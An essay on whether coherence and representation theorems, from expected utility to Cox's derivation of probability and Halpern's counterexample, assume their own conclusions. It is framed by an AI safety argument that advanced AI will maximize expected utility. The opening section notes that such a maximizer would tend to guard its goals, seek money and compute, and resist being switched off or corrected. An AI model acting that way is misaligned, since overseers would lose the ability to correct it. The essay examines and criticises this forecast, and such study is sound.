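# Do coherence and representation theorems for rational agents assume their own conclusions?

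## The argument about AI, and how a proof can assume what it proves

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of rational choice under uncertainty. It applies to any agent, meaning anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, called a utility, for how much it values that outcome. It then picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is. Beginning with Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s, theorists have derived this rule, and the probabilities it uses, from short lists of conditions on what a rational agent may prefer or believe.

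The conditions look modest. A typical one requires that an agent who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. Yet together they imply a complete formula for behaviour, which raises the question of whether the theorists, who already knew the formula, built it into the conditions. The same question arises about derivations of the rules of probability and of the mathematics of quantum theory. For expected utility, the question has some practical importance because people now use the theorems to support a forecast about artificial intelligence.

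### The forecast

The argument has four steps.

1. An agent that others can exploit, or that defeats its own purposes, loses things it values.
2. Only an agent that chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility is safe from such losses.
3. Advanced AI systems will not be open to such losses, because developers, competitors or the systems themselves will remove the weakness.
4. So advanced AI systems will act as expected-utility maximizers.

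People who work on AI safety care about the conclusion because they expect that a maximizer would tend to guard its goals and resist correction. Such an agent can usually get more of whatever it values if it has more money and computing power, and it will usually get less if somebody switches it off or gives it different goals.

The best-known statement of the argument is *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In one example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. Provided she likes apples, she would have done better not to trade, however she values apples against oranges. Her plan was a dominated strategy, meaning that another available plan does at least as well in every case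 and better in at least one. Yudkowsky claims more generally that if no consistent set of relative values can explain an agent's trades, then some rearrangement of the trades would have left the agent with more. Arguments of this type, in which an agent that breaks an axiom can end up with a result worse by its own standards, are called coherence arguments.

Yudkowsky extends the idea to gambles and holds that a large family of theorems singles out expected utility. He says in a footnote that the essay's demonstrations are "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", not proofs, which he leaves to the mathematical literature.

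The words "as if" in step 2 mean that the forecast concerns what an AI does, and the AI need not contain a utility function. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as possible. The administrator's choices will at least roughly fit a consistent price per life, even if he would be ashamed to think of one. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but he argues that a sufficiently powerful machine would still look coherent to people because its mistakes would be too subtle for them to notice.

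Levine (2026) gives a more cautious version in *Math for AI Safety*, an invitation to mathematicians. He supports step 3 with an argument from selection: an agent with circular preferences will pay to trade its way round the circle, and competition may over time favour agents that behave like maximizers, whoever designed them and for whatever purpose. He adds that reinforcement learning, the main method for training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward and so builds in an explicit objective, although trained systems often do not adopt that reward as their own goal. Levine's "may" is much weaker than the "will" of step 3, because competition removes only the weaknesses that somebody finds and exploits, and an agent could keep the others indefinitely.

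### What the theorems prove

An example from *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making* (Suppes, 1956) illustrates the formula. A bread distributor must choose among three orders the evening before delivery. Grocers buy less when it rains, so his profit depends on the weather. Suppes did not specify the probability of rain, so suppose the distributor puts it at one half and values every dollar equally.

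| Loaves ordered | Profit if it rains | Profit if it stays dry | Average at a 50% chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | $21.00 | $21.00 | $21.00 |
| 800 | $19.00 | $24.00 | $21.50 |
| 900 | $17.00 | $26.50 | $21.75 |

He should order 900 loaves. If he thought rain was 70% likely, the averages would be $21.00, $20.50 and $19.85, and he should order 700. If a bad day would hurt him more than a good day would please him, he would replace the dollar amounts with utilities that reflect this and do the same calculation.

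An axiom is a premise accepted without proof. In choice theory, the axioms are mostly conditions on preferences. Completeness, for instance, requires that the agent either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. A representation theorem proves that preferences or beliefs that obey certain axioms can be described by a certain formula, such as expected utility. The most famous representation theorem for choice is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who took probabilities as given and derived the utilities. These theorems usually also establish how far the numbers are fixed. For expected utility, the agent's preferences determine everything except the zero point and the size of the unit, which are also what differ between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

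Many representation theorems are "if and only if" results, meaning that an agent satisfies the axioms exactly when it fits the formula. As the economists Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019) point out in *What are axiomatizations good for?*, if a survey shows that the choices of 78% of people are consistent with maximizing a utility function, then the choices of exactly 78% are consistent with the equivalent axioms. Because the axioms and the formula describe the same behaviour, a representation theorem alone cannot make the forecast about AI any more probable than the axioms already were. It also doesn't establish anything about exploitation, since it links preferences to a formula and doesn't involve losses. Step 2 therefore also needs a coherence argument for each axiom.

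Some axioms fall outside this equivalence. The conclusion requires completeness, because an agent that ranks its options by a number can compare any two of them. But it does not require the strongest axiom in Suppes's own derivation of expected utility. That axiom says that for any two decisions there is a third whose result, in every state of the weather, is worth exactly halfway between theirs. Halfway between ordering 700 and ordering 900 loaves would be $19.00 in the rain and $23.75 in the dry. Ordering 800 gives $19.00 and $24.00, which is 25 cents too much in the dry. Even if it matched exactly, the axiom would then require further orders between the existing ones. Suppes notes that the axiom, together with some of the others, implies infinitely many decisions if the agent strictly prefers any decision to another.

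The distributor can maximize his expected profit with only three orders to choose from. The proof uses the axiom, but the conclusion can hold without it. Suppes called such premises "structure axioms", and they are now usually called structural axioms. He said that the theory did not apply to the distributor, not that the distributor was irrational for having too few options. He also warned that the line between structural axioms and axioms of rationality is not always clear. One of his eleven axioms changes category depending on which others accompany it. He classed completeness as a pure axiom of rationality, a judgement that later critics of the AI argument reject.

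### Four different complaints

Someone who objects that a theorem assumes what it proves may mean any of four things.

The mildest complaint is that the premises together entail the conclusion, which is true of every valid proof. The complaint sounds worse when the theorem is an "if and only if", because the premises and the conclusion then have the same content, but this is still not a fault. Gilboa and colleagues concede that such theorems are "useless for those who can immediately see all tautologies" and point out that everybody else can learn from them. A person may find it absurd to maximize a function where love or grief is at stake, yet readily agree that her preferences should be complete and should not form cycles. In simple settings, those two conditions amount to maximizing some utility function. Once she sees the proof, she has to accept the maximizing or give up one of the conditions,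 and either response is legitimate.

A proof has a more serious problem if it uses an assumption that its author did not list. The hidden premise can be in a definition or a piece of notation as well as in a skipped step. For example, a theorist who lets the agent name a price for every possible swap has assumed completeness before writing down any axioms. Gilboa and colleagues observe that every axiomatization makes implicit assumptions about which data are available, in addition to its explicit assumptions about what patterns the data show. The surest way to expose a hidden premise is to find a counter-model, which here is a system that satisfies every listed assumption but violates the conclusion. The author can then repair the theorem by adding the missing premise, and readers have to decide whether they believe that premise.

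Most of the controversy comes from the complaint that the theorist knew the answer and picked the premise because it yields that answer. This is a claim about the theorist's motive and the history of the theorem. Someone who didn't know where the axioms would lead could have written down the same list, and the proof would be the same.

Finally, a premise may be false of the systems to which people apply the theorem. Euclid's proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees is valid, but a navigator who applies it to a triangle spanning the Atlantic will get the wrong answer. Levine raises this kind of worry about the classical picture of the maximizing agent. That picture assumes unlimited computing power, since the agent must update its beliefs exactly and search a space of possible futures that grows exponentially. If a premise is false of AI systems, the theorem does not support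 the forecast about AI, even if its proof is valid.

### When the theorist knew the answer in advance

Decision theorists have been fairly open about working backwards from the result they want to the axioms. Suppes described the task as finding unobjectionable postulates that would give numerical probabilities and utilities both in and outside games of chance, and he expected compromises. One of his axioms introduces constant decisions, which have the same consequence whatever the weather. For the bread distributor, a constant decision would be an order that earns $26.50 in both sun and rain, but no such order exists. Suppes included these decisions, or something equally strong, because they were "necessary to obtain the summary result we want".

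The fact that an axiom was chosen for its result does not show that the argument begs the question. An argument begs the question when it relies on a premise that nobody who doubted the conclusion would have reason to grant, and doubters may still accept an axiom chosen for its result. Karl Popper made a related charge of circularity against scientific hypotheses. He thought it suspiciously circular to explain a fact with a hypothesis when that fact is the only evidence for the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives the standard reply that this is not circular, because the fact is evidence for the hypothesis while the hypothesis explains the fact, and these are different relations.

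That reply only partly carries over to choice theory, where the axiom is supposed to be a reason to believe the conclusion. If the only reason to accept the axiom is that it delivers the conclusion, then each supports the other and the argument is circular. The argument avoids circularity if there are independent reasons to accept the axiom, for example that it is plausible on its own or that agents who violate it lose money.

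The opposite mistake is the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether origins ever matter, in a debate known as prediction versus accommodation. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, defines a hypothesis as accommodating data if its author designed it to fit them, and as predicting them if it fits without such design. A hypothesis can therefore predict data that were already known. Astronomers knew about the drift in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity, but the theory counts as predicting it because, on the usual account, Einstein did not use the drift to build the theory.

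In the nineteenth century, William Whewell thought successful predictions were especially convincing evidence for a hypothesis. John Maynard Keynes disagreed in 1921, calling the peculiar virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason is what makes the hypothesis more credible.

Facts can support a hypothesis even if its author built it to fit them. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of computing the average of a class's test scores and then hypothesizing that the average is that figure. This hypothesis is built entirely from the data, yet it could hardly be better supported. Even the milder view that prediction is intrinsically better than accommodation has few defenders. Dellsén objects that it gives a mysterious importance to how a hypothesis originated, which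 no current theory of justification provides for.

The remaining view is that a theory's origin is evidence of something else. Patrick Maher's thought experiment, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why this view is appealing. One person watches 99 coin flips, repeats the sequence and predicts that flip 100 will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 results beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone trusts the second person more about flip 100, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method. Marc Lange then changed the case so that the flips simply alternate between heads and tails. The difference in trust almost disappears, since anyone can now see the pattern.

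Philosophers disagree about which flaw accommodation is a sign of. Peter Lipton's answer was fudging. A theorist who has to reach a known result is under pressure to add contrived assumptions, and is a poor judge of how contrived they are. For example, chemists once believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When some substances turned out to gain weight as they burned, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, instead blame overfitting. A curve with enough adjustable parameters will pass close to every data point, but it follows the noise along with the signal and then forecasts badly. They suggest that accommodation is defective only where the method fails to guard against this. If anyone can score two theories for both fit and simplicity,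 asking how each was developed adds nothing.

In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), John Worrall argues that whether evidence supports a theory depends on the logical relation between them, not on which came first. For example, the wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp, but an experimenter can calculate it from the bright and dark fringes that the light makes after passing through two slits. Those fringes then support the theory with that wavelength filled in only if there is separate evidence for the wave theory.

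Most of this applies to axioms, with adjustments. A published theorem is in the position that Hitchcock and Sober regard as harmless, because every reader can inspect the listed premises. Overfitting has no exact counterpart, since a proof contains no noise. The nearest thing is an axiom so specific that its only effect is to exclude one rival formula. Worrall's point fits better. If a set of axioms leaves several formulas open and the theorist adds one more to single out the familiar formula, the familiarity of the result doesn't support the other axioms, which need support from elsewhere. Lipton's point fits best, because much of the evidence for an axiom is the feeling that it is obvious, and a theorist who needs the axiom for a theorem is poorly placed to judge whether it is.

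Defenders can also reply that working backwards is the right method. Nelson Goodman described this kind of procedure, and John Rawls named it reflective equilibrium. A person goes back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases, revising whichever seems less secure until the two agree. On this view, sensible consequences count in favour of an axiom and absurd ones count against it, even if the person knew the consequences from the start. The reply is strong where there is evidence for the conclusion that doesn't depend on the axioms. Experiments confirm quantum theory whatever anyone thinks of its axioms, so a physicist may reasonably choose axioms because they imply the theory.

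The reply does much less for the AI argument. Any credibility an axiom gets from expected utility can't help persuade someone who doubts expected utility. Reflective equilibrium is also a way for people to decide which principles to endorse, while step 4 is a prediction about machines. Even if thoughtful people would settle on the axioms, that is at most indirect evidence that a trained system will obey them.

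### Five tests

The complaints call for different evidence, so it helps to put the same questions to every theorem.

1. Did the author state each premise from the start? A premise that came to light only after publication was a hidden one. Its late arrival does not make it false, but it does mean that earlier confidence in the theorem rested on an incomplete list.

2. Are there counter-models when one premise is dropped? If a system satisfies all the others and violates the conclusion, the missing premise does real work and the theorem is only as credible as that premise. If no such system exists, the premise is redundant, and an objection to it leaves the theorem intact.

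3. Would someone who doubts the conclusion accept the premise? This is the test for begging the question, and it also corrects for the theorist's own bias about what is obvious. The answer can differ from one audience to another.

4. Do quite different premises reach the same result? Yudkowsky rests much of his case on this, with his image in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* of "multiple spotlights" trained on a single structure. Convergence is good evidence against fudging, since it is hard to tune many unrelated lists of axioms to one answer by accident. It is worth much less if the lists share the disputed premise under different names.

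5. Does the premise hold in the application? Neither the proof nor its history can settle this. The bread distributor fails one of Suppes's axioms merely because he has three orders to choose from, and for an AI system the answer depends on how its developers trained it and what it does when someone offers it the choices that the axiom describes.

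## Cox's derivation of probability from common sense

Expected utility weights each outcome by its probability, so an argument for it needs a reason why an agent's degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. Most of probability theory follows from two rules. The product rule is that the probability of "A and B" equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A. The sum rule is that the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1.

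If a probability is a frequency, both rules are simple arithmetic. Suppose someone draws two balls from a box of two white balls and one black one, without putting the first back. Over many trials the first ball is white two thirds of the time, and in half of those trials the second is white too, so both are white in one third. The physicist Richard Cox wanted to justify the same rules where there is nothing to count. One of his examples in *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation* (1946) is the problem of finding the smallest number of cubes that is enough to make up every sufficiently large whole number. The mathematician G. H. Hardy had concluded from calculations on tens of thousands of numbers that the answer was almost certainly not 8 or 7, and probably not 6. Hardy's "probably" was reasonable, but it can't refer to a frequency, because the answer is a single fixed number.

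Cox hoped to start from two notions that "appeal rather immediately to common sense" (quoted in Halpern 1999, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*). He made no use of frequencies or bets.

### The two premises

Cox assigns a number to how credible a proposition is, given certain information. At this stage he does not fix the scale.

Cox assumes that belief in A determines belief in not-A, so belief in not-A equals S(belief in A) for some function S.

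Cox's premise about "and" is that belief in "A and B" depends only on the belief in A and the belief in B given A. For example, he says that to judge whether a man can run to a distant place and back without stopping, one needs to judge only whether the man can get there and whether he could get back having already run there. So there is a function F such that belief in "A and B" equals F(belief in B given A, belief in A). Cox doesn't assume that F is multiplication, which is what he sets out to prove.

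The premises contain two large assumptions. One is that a degree of belief is a single real number. As Halpern points out, any two numbers can be ranked, so an agent with numerical beliefs never finds two propositions incomparable. This assumption plays the same role for beliefs as completeness does for preferences. Cox was more cautious than many of his followers. He denied that one proposition always gives another a degree of credibility. For example, the proposition that Caesar invaded Britain gives no degree of credibility to the proposition that tomorrow will be warmer than today. He also doubted that every reasonable expectation has a precise numerical value.

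The other assumption is that the same F applies to every subject. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn had doubted that beliefs drawn from testimony, memory, analogy and long calculations all follow the same laws. Cox (1961), in *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, answered him with examples. Every extra entry in a bank statement is another chance for an error that makes the final balance wrong, just as every extra card is another chance for a run of luck to end. The medieval traveller Sir John Maundeville wrote that Noah's Ark could still be seen on Mount Ararat. To believe him, one must believe that he wrote from recollection rather than imagination, that his memory was sound, and that he or his informants had seen the Ark. These examples make a single F plausible, but Cox offers no other support for it, and the rest of the proof assumes it.

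### Why beliefs multiply

Suppose the runner has to cover the distance three times, going out, back, and out again. This gives four events, each contained in the one before: he starts, he completes one leg, he completes two, and he completes three. Let z be the belief that he completes the first leg, y the belief that he completes the second given the first, and x the belief that he completes the third given the first two.

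There are two ways to work out the belief that he completes all three.

1. Combine the first two legs, which gives F(y, z), and then add the third. The result is F(x, F(y, z)).
2. Combine the last two legs, given the first, which gives F(x, y), and then bring in the first. The result is F(F(x, y), z).

Both describe the same achievement, so they have to agree:

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)

Mathematicians call this the associativity equation. It says that grouping makes no difference, and multiplication is the most familiar operation that satisfies it.

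So far the argument proves the equation only for numbers that occur as somebody's beliefs about some chain of events. Cox needs it for all values of x, y and z, as he says right after deriving it. If there are only finitely many propositions, most triples of numbers never occur, and Halpern's later counterexample relies on this gap. The requirement is a structural axiom, since an agent with only a few beliefs could obey the rules of probability without it.

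Cox then assumes that F is smooth, so that he can use calculus. In the 1961 version, Cox takes the rate at which F changes with its second input and divides it by the rate at which F changes with its first. Call this ratio G. Associativity implies that in the product G(x, y) × G(y, z), the middle number y must cancel out. With ordinary multiplication, for example, G(x, y) is x/y, and (x/y) × (y/z) is x/z. Cox shows that y cancels only if G has the form of a constant times H(x)/H(y), for some function H. Integrating gives a function w, which amounts to a new scale for beliefs, such that

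w(F(x, y)) = w(x) × w(y)

F is therefore multiplication after a change of scale, though it may not look like multiplication on the original scale. For instance, people who reported their beliefs as logarithms would add them.

The division also requires F to change when its first input changes. According to Van Horn's *Constructing a logic of plausible inference* (2003), Cox's 1946 proof tacitly assumes that F is strictly monotonic, meaning that it always rises, or always falls, as either input rises. Cox would have had little reason to notice this assumption if he expected F to be multiplication, since multiplying by a positive number preserves a strict increase.

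### The rule for "not" and the choice of scale

From here on, beliefs are measured on the scale where they multiply and certainty is 1. Since not-not-A is the same proposition as A, applying S twice must return the original number: S(S(x)) = x. Many functions satisfy this equation, including 1 − x and (1 − x)/(1 + x), so Cox narrows the choice by also requiring S to agree with the product rule.

In the example of the runner who goes out and back, let y be the degree of belief that he gets out and x that he gets out and back. The degree of belief that he gets back, given that he got out, is then x/y. He might instead get out but fail to return.

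- Starting from his getting out, the belief in this is y × S(x/y).
- Starting from his not completing both legs, it is S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x)). The fraction is the belief that he never got out, given that he didn't complete both legs.

The two expressions must be equal. If y is 0.8 and x is 0.4, the function 1 − x gives 0.4 both ways. The function (1 − x)/(1 + x) gives about 0.267 one way and 0.252 the other, so it fails. Cox again assumes that the equation holds for all numbers and that S is smooth, and proves that the only solutions have the form

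(belief in A)^r + (belief in not-A)^r = 1

for some fixed power r. Raising every belief to the power r turns this into the sum rule, and the product rule survives, because powers of products are products of powers.

The power r is a matter of convention. Here are the runner's chances as one person might report them, next to the reports of someone who squares every probability first.

| | Probability | Squared probability |
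|---|---|---|
| He gets out | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| He gets back, given that he got out | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| He gets out and back | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| He doesn't get out | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The squared beliefs still multiply, since 0.64 × 0.25 is 0.16. The squared beliefs that he does and doesn't get out add up to only 0.68, but their square roots add up to 1. The two people have the same information. Cox compares the choice of scale to stating a staircase's steepness as an angle or as the ratio of a step's height to its width. He proved that beliefs obeying his premises can be converted into probabilities, whatever scale people report them on. The proof doesn't supply the probabilities themselves, except those of certainty and impossibility.

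### A belief system that follows the weakest link

Another natural rule is that a chain is as credible as its weakest link, so F(x, y) is the smaller of x and y. Grouping doesn't matter under this rule either, since the smallest of three numbers is the same however one pairs them. In 1990 Didier Dubois and Henri Prade combined the rule with S(x) = 1 − x and obtained a counter-model. As Halpern reports, their system satisfies both of Cox's visible premises, but no change of scale turns it into probability.

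A simple system of this kind has three grades of belief: 1 for what a person is sure of, 0 for what she has ruled out, and ½ for everything else. Suppose she knows that exactly one of three keys opens a door. Her belief in each key is ½, and so is her belief that it is either the first or the second. Given that it is one of those two, her belief that it is the first is again ½. The weakest-link rule takes the smaller of these last two beliefs, which gives ½ and matches her belief in the first key, whereas multiplying them would give ¼.

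Rescaling the beliefs doesn't solve this, because equal beliefs stay equal on any scale. "The first key" and "the first or the second" would have to be equally probable, so the second key would have probability zero. By the same reasoning, every key would have probability zero, even though one of them certainly opens the door.

Strict monotonicity excludes this system. If one link is at ½ and the other rises from ½ to 1, the weakest-link rule keeps the combined value at ½. Van Horn confirms that the condition is essential, because the rule is allowed if F is only required not to fall when an input rises. Cox's smoothness assumption happens to exclude the rule too, because the function has a sharp corner where its two inputs are equal. But few people who reason by the weakest link would abandon the rule for that reason, and *The Cox Theorem*, a later proof that avoids calculus, rejects even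 continuity as an assumption about propositions.

The case against the weakest-link rule therefore depends on whether strict monotonicity is common sense. If new evidence made the runner's return leg more credible and his outward leg no less so, most people would become more confident that he will complete both. Van Horn appeals to this intuition and admits that some people don't share it. I find it hard to resist, but it can't persuade someone who defends the weakest-link rule, because it directly contradicts her view.

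### Whether Cox fitted F to the product rule

Cox gave F two inputs, the probability of A and the probability of B given A, which are exactly the two quantities that the product rule multiplies. He knew the rule, so the match is unlikely to be an accident. He was also alert to the danger of assuming what he set out to derive. He complained that John Maynard Keynes's axioms for probability were so elaborate that it was as if Euclid had put Pythagoras's theorem among his postulates, and he doubted that anyone could have thought of such axioms without coloured balls, dice or coins in mind.

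Cox defended his choice of inputs only briefly in 1946. He gave the example of the runner and called the premise the least restrictive one possible, but he didn't go through the alternatives. Myron Tribus later did, and Van Horn repeats the exercise. Belief in "A and B" might depend on any combination of four beliefs: in A, in B, in A given B, and in B given A. There are 15 combinations, or nine if one treats A and B symmetrically.

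Van Horn rules out five of the nine candidates. The most tempting of these computes the belief in "A and B" from only the separate beliefs in A and in B. It fails because the same separate beliefs can require different answers. Suppose a fair coin is tossed and A is "heads". If B is "tails", A and B are equally credible, but "A and B" is impossible. If B is also "heads", the separate beliefs are unchanged, but "A and B" is as credible as "heads".

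Four candidates remain, and Van Horn concedes that there is no completely compelling reason to choose one over the others. *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions* uses the same method and leaves only two, but Van Horn finds Tribus's grounds for excluding some of the four unconvincing. One of the four has only Cox's two inputs, and the other three add more to them. Cox's choice therefore assumes only that no further inputs are needed, a modest assumption that someone who had never seen the product rule could accept. If knowing the answer compromised the derivation, it more likely did so through the unlisted premise of strict monotonicity.

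### Jaynes and the word "consistency"

The physicist E. T. Jaynes did most to spread the result. In *The Quantitative Rules* (1994), a draft chapter of his textbook, he derives the rules from three desiderata, or things one would want from a reasoning system:

1. Real numbers represent degrees of plausibility.
2. The system agrees qualitatively with common sense.
3. The system is consistent.

Purdue Mechanical Engineering's *The common sense assumptions that give rise to the basic probability rules* presents these assumptions as a specification for a robot. To be consistent, the robot must get the same result from different routes to a conclusion, use all the relevant evidence, and assign equivalent plausibilities in equivalent states of knowledge.

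Calling these conditions desiderata is more candid than calling them axioms, because a designer is free to want something else. But the third desideratum, consistency, has encouraged the stronger reading that anyone who departs from probability contradicts herself. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) still describes probability as the only consistent extension of logic to partial truths. The woman with the three keys is a counterexample. She reaches the same answer by every route, and she can use all her evidence and treat equivalent situations alike. She does violate strict monotonicity, but that condition belongs under the desideratum of common sense.

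### Objections to classical logic and to single numbers

The philosopher Mark Colyvan makes a similar complaint about overstatement in *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* (2004). He argues that the theorem depends on assumptions about logic, and so cannot show that probability is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty. For example, the equation S(S(x)) = x relies on not-not-A being equivalent to A. This equivalence holds in classical logic, where every proposition is either true or false, but not in intuitionistic logic, which ties truth to proof.

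*From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* (2003) gives a reason someone might want a different logic. With little evidence either way, it seems reasonable to have a low degree of belief in both a proposition and its negation, but the sum rule forbids this. An intuitionist need not be certain of "A or not-A", so her degrees of belief in A and not-A can add up to less than 1.

Van Horn replies by limiting his version to statements that are definitely true or false, such as "Jim is over six feet tall". "Jim is tall" is too vague, but one can replace it with "Mary said that Jim is tall". This deals with vagueness but doesn't answer the intuitionist, who rejects classical logic for other reasons. Her disagreement with Cox is at least explicit, because he stated the logical rules he was using.

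The mathematician Glenn Shafer objects to describing a person's attitude to A with a single number. His theory of belief functions uses two, one for how far the evidence supports A and one for how far it supports not-A. Both can be zero. In Shafer's example, someone who knows nothing about whether there is life around the star Sirius might give "life" and "no life" a probability of ½ each. But she could also list three possibilities: life, planets without life, and no planets. Equal shares now give life a probability of ⅓, although she has learned nothing about Sirius.

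Van Horn answers that the longer list does contain information, because whoever writes it knows that life there requires planets. The two probabilities therefore belong to different states of knowledge. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that one number is the best way to represent ignorance. Van Horn grants that Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, have too many competing methods for representing ignorance.

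Cox's premise about negation depends on using a single number for each belief, since a person who needs separate numbers for A and not-A can't calculate one from the other. In an email discussion, Van Horn (1999) defended the premise by arguing that any evidence for A is evidence against not-A, and that raising one belief without lowering the other allows that both might be true. The argument works if the numbers already measure overall credibility. But in Shafer's theory they measure support, and evidence for A can't lower the support for not-A if it was zero to begin with.

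Two-number systems also have practical uses. In *The Geometry of Knowing*, Jah (2026) tracked a simulated object in orbit with a standard probabilistic filter and with one based on possibility theory, which gives each event an upper and a lower grade. Both final estimates were accurate to about a metre. Along the way, the probabilistic filter's estimate was off by kilometres, and its output showed no lasting sign of the error. The possibility-based filter gave earlier warning of trouble and kept a record of it. This was a single scenario, and a different probabilistic filter might have done better, but such evidence bears on whether one number is enough.

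Paul Snow, whose email Van Horn quoted in 1999, thought that readers had misinterpreted Cox as making a single probability distribution obligatory. Van Horn replied that Cox's own views didn't matter, because ideas should be judged on their merits. His last argument in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference* is that single numbers are the simplest option, and that two-number theories lack the simple and widely used rule of maximizing expected utility. That may be a good reason for an engineer to choose probability, but it doesn't help someone who wants to derive expected utility from premises that a doubter would accept, because it recommends the single-number premise on the grounds that it leads to expected utility.

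## Halpern's counterexample to Cox and the repairs that followed

Strict monotonicity excludes the weakest-link rule, but Cox's proof needs more. Cox proved the associativity equation only for beliefs that occur together in a chain of events, and then used it for all numbers. In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (1999) showed that this step can fail. He constructed a system of beliefs that no change of scale can turn into probability, even though its F is smooth and strictly increasing and it follows the ordinary rule S(x) = 1 − x.

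### Twelve possibilities

Halpern's agent considers twelve possibilities, exactly one of which is true. They fall into four groups of three, A to D. Each possibility has a weight, and the agent's beliefs are initially ordinary probabilities proportional to these weights. The weights in group A are 3, 2 and 6, so if she knows that the truth is in group A, her belief in the first possibility is 3/11. If she then learns that the third possibility is false, her belief in the first rises to 3/5.

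Halpern alters only the weights in group D, which are 3, 2 and 14, by moving a tiny amount δ from the first possibility to the second. The agent uses the altered weights while all three possibilities are open and the original weights once she has ruled one out.

| Group | Weights | Belief in the first, given the first or second | Belief in the first or second, given the group | Belief in the first, given the group |
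|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| B | 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| C | 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| D | 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In every row, F has to combine the third and fourth columns into the last one. Multiplication does this for A, B and C but gives 3/19 for D, which is slightly too much. (Halpern also multiplies all the weights in B by 10⁴, in C by 10⁸ and in D by 10¹⁸. This makes no difference within a group, but it keeps sets that mix the groups from making conflicting demands on F.)

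Now suppose that there were some other scale, w, on which the agent's beliefs did multiply.

- Row D gives w((3 − δ)/19) = w(3/5) × w(5/19), and by row B the last factor is w(5/11) × w(11/19).
- Row C gives w(3/19) = w(3/11) × w(11/19), and by row A the first factor is w(3/5) × w(5/11).

The new scale would give 3/19 and (3 − δ)/19 the same value, w(3/5) × w(5/11) × w(11/19). But this agent holds them as different degrees of belief, and a change of scale must keep different degrees of belief distinct, so no such scale exists.

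Her beliefs in a proposition and its negation still add up to 1, and her beliefs in mutually exclusive propositions still add as probabilities do. Halpern chooses δ small enough that any original belief that was stronger than another remains stronger. Only finitely many pairs of beliefs occur, so the agent's beliefs fix F at only finitely many points. Halpern proves that a smooth, strictly increasing function passes through all of them, so her beliefs satisfy the conditions that rule out the weakest-link rule.

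### Why Cox's argument doesn't apply

Cox's argument for associativity requires a chain of three steps, but group B has only two. Given the group, the agent's belief in the first or second possibility is 11/19, and given that one of those two is true, her belief in the first is 5/11. A third step would require a proposition that she believes to degree 3/5 given the first possibility, but that possibility is a single point with no parts. The step from 5/11 to 3/5 occurs in group A, in a different chain. No chain contains all three numbers, so F need not be associative for them.

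A small addition supplies the missing step. Suppose the agent also considers a draw, unrelated to the twelve possibilities, from a bag of three red balls and two blue ones. Her belief in red is 3/5, whatever else is true. How strongly should she believe, given group B, that the first possibility holds and the ball is red?

1. She can combine red with the first possibility, given the first or second. Row A gives F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11. She then brings in the 11/19, and row C gives 3/19.
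2. She can start from her belief in the first possibility given the group, which is 5/19, and then bring in red. Row D gives F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19.

She has two answers to one question. If she keeps the same F, she can't reason consistently about the bag. Most of the repairs described below depend on the idea that a reasonable agent could reason consistently about it.

The agent's beliefs never differ from the original probabilities by more than δ, so in practice she is hard to distinguish from someone who uses probability. Halpern conjectured that every function satisfying Cox's conditions is in some sense close to a rescaled probability, though he didn't settle what "close" should mean. If he is right, the counterexample hardly affects predictions of how an agent will behave, though it does more to weaken the claim that probability is the only reasonable system.

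According to Halpern, Hans Reichenbach and János Aczél made a leap similar to Cox's in their own derivations, as did Jaynes when he presented Cox's proof. The counterexample also refutes several versions of the theorem from the AI literature and a related theorem by Terrence Fine about comparisons such as "A given B is at least as probable as C given D". The psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne had found the same kind of error in a model of choice in 1981 and knew of at least two other cases. People who expect F to turn out to be multiplication, which is associative for all numbers, have little reason to ask where F has been proved associative.

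### The dispute over what Cox had assumed

Halpern originally wrote that Cox too had failed to see the need for the equation to hold everywhere. Paul Snow replied in *Cox's Theorem* (1999), a message to a research mailing list, that Cox makes this assumption in his 1946 paper, right after introducing the equation. Snow wrote because other scholars had criticized his colleague for relying on a theorem that now seemed doubtful. Halpern answered that he was embarrassed to admit Snow was right, but that this affected neither his own results nor their interpretation. Snow then announced in *counterexample to cox* (1999) that the "false counterexample incident" was over.

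Snow was right about the logic, because Halpern's agent violates a premise that Cox stated. The agent is a counterexample to the many later versions of the theorem that omit this premise, but not to Cox's 1946 theorem. The correction didn't spread very well, and in 2006 *The Cox Theorem* still called Cox's step a "logical mistake".

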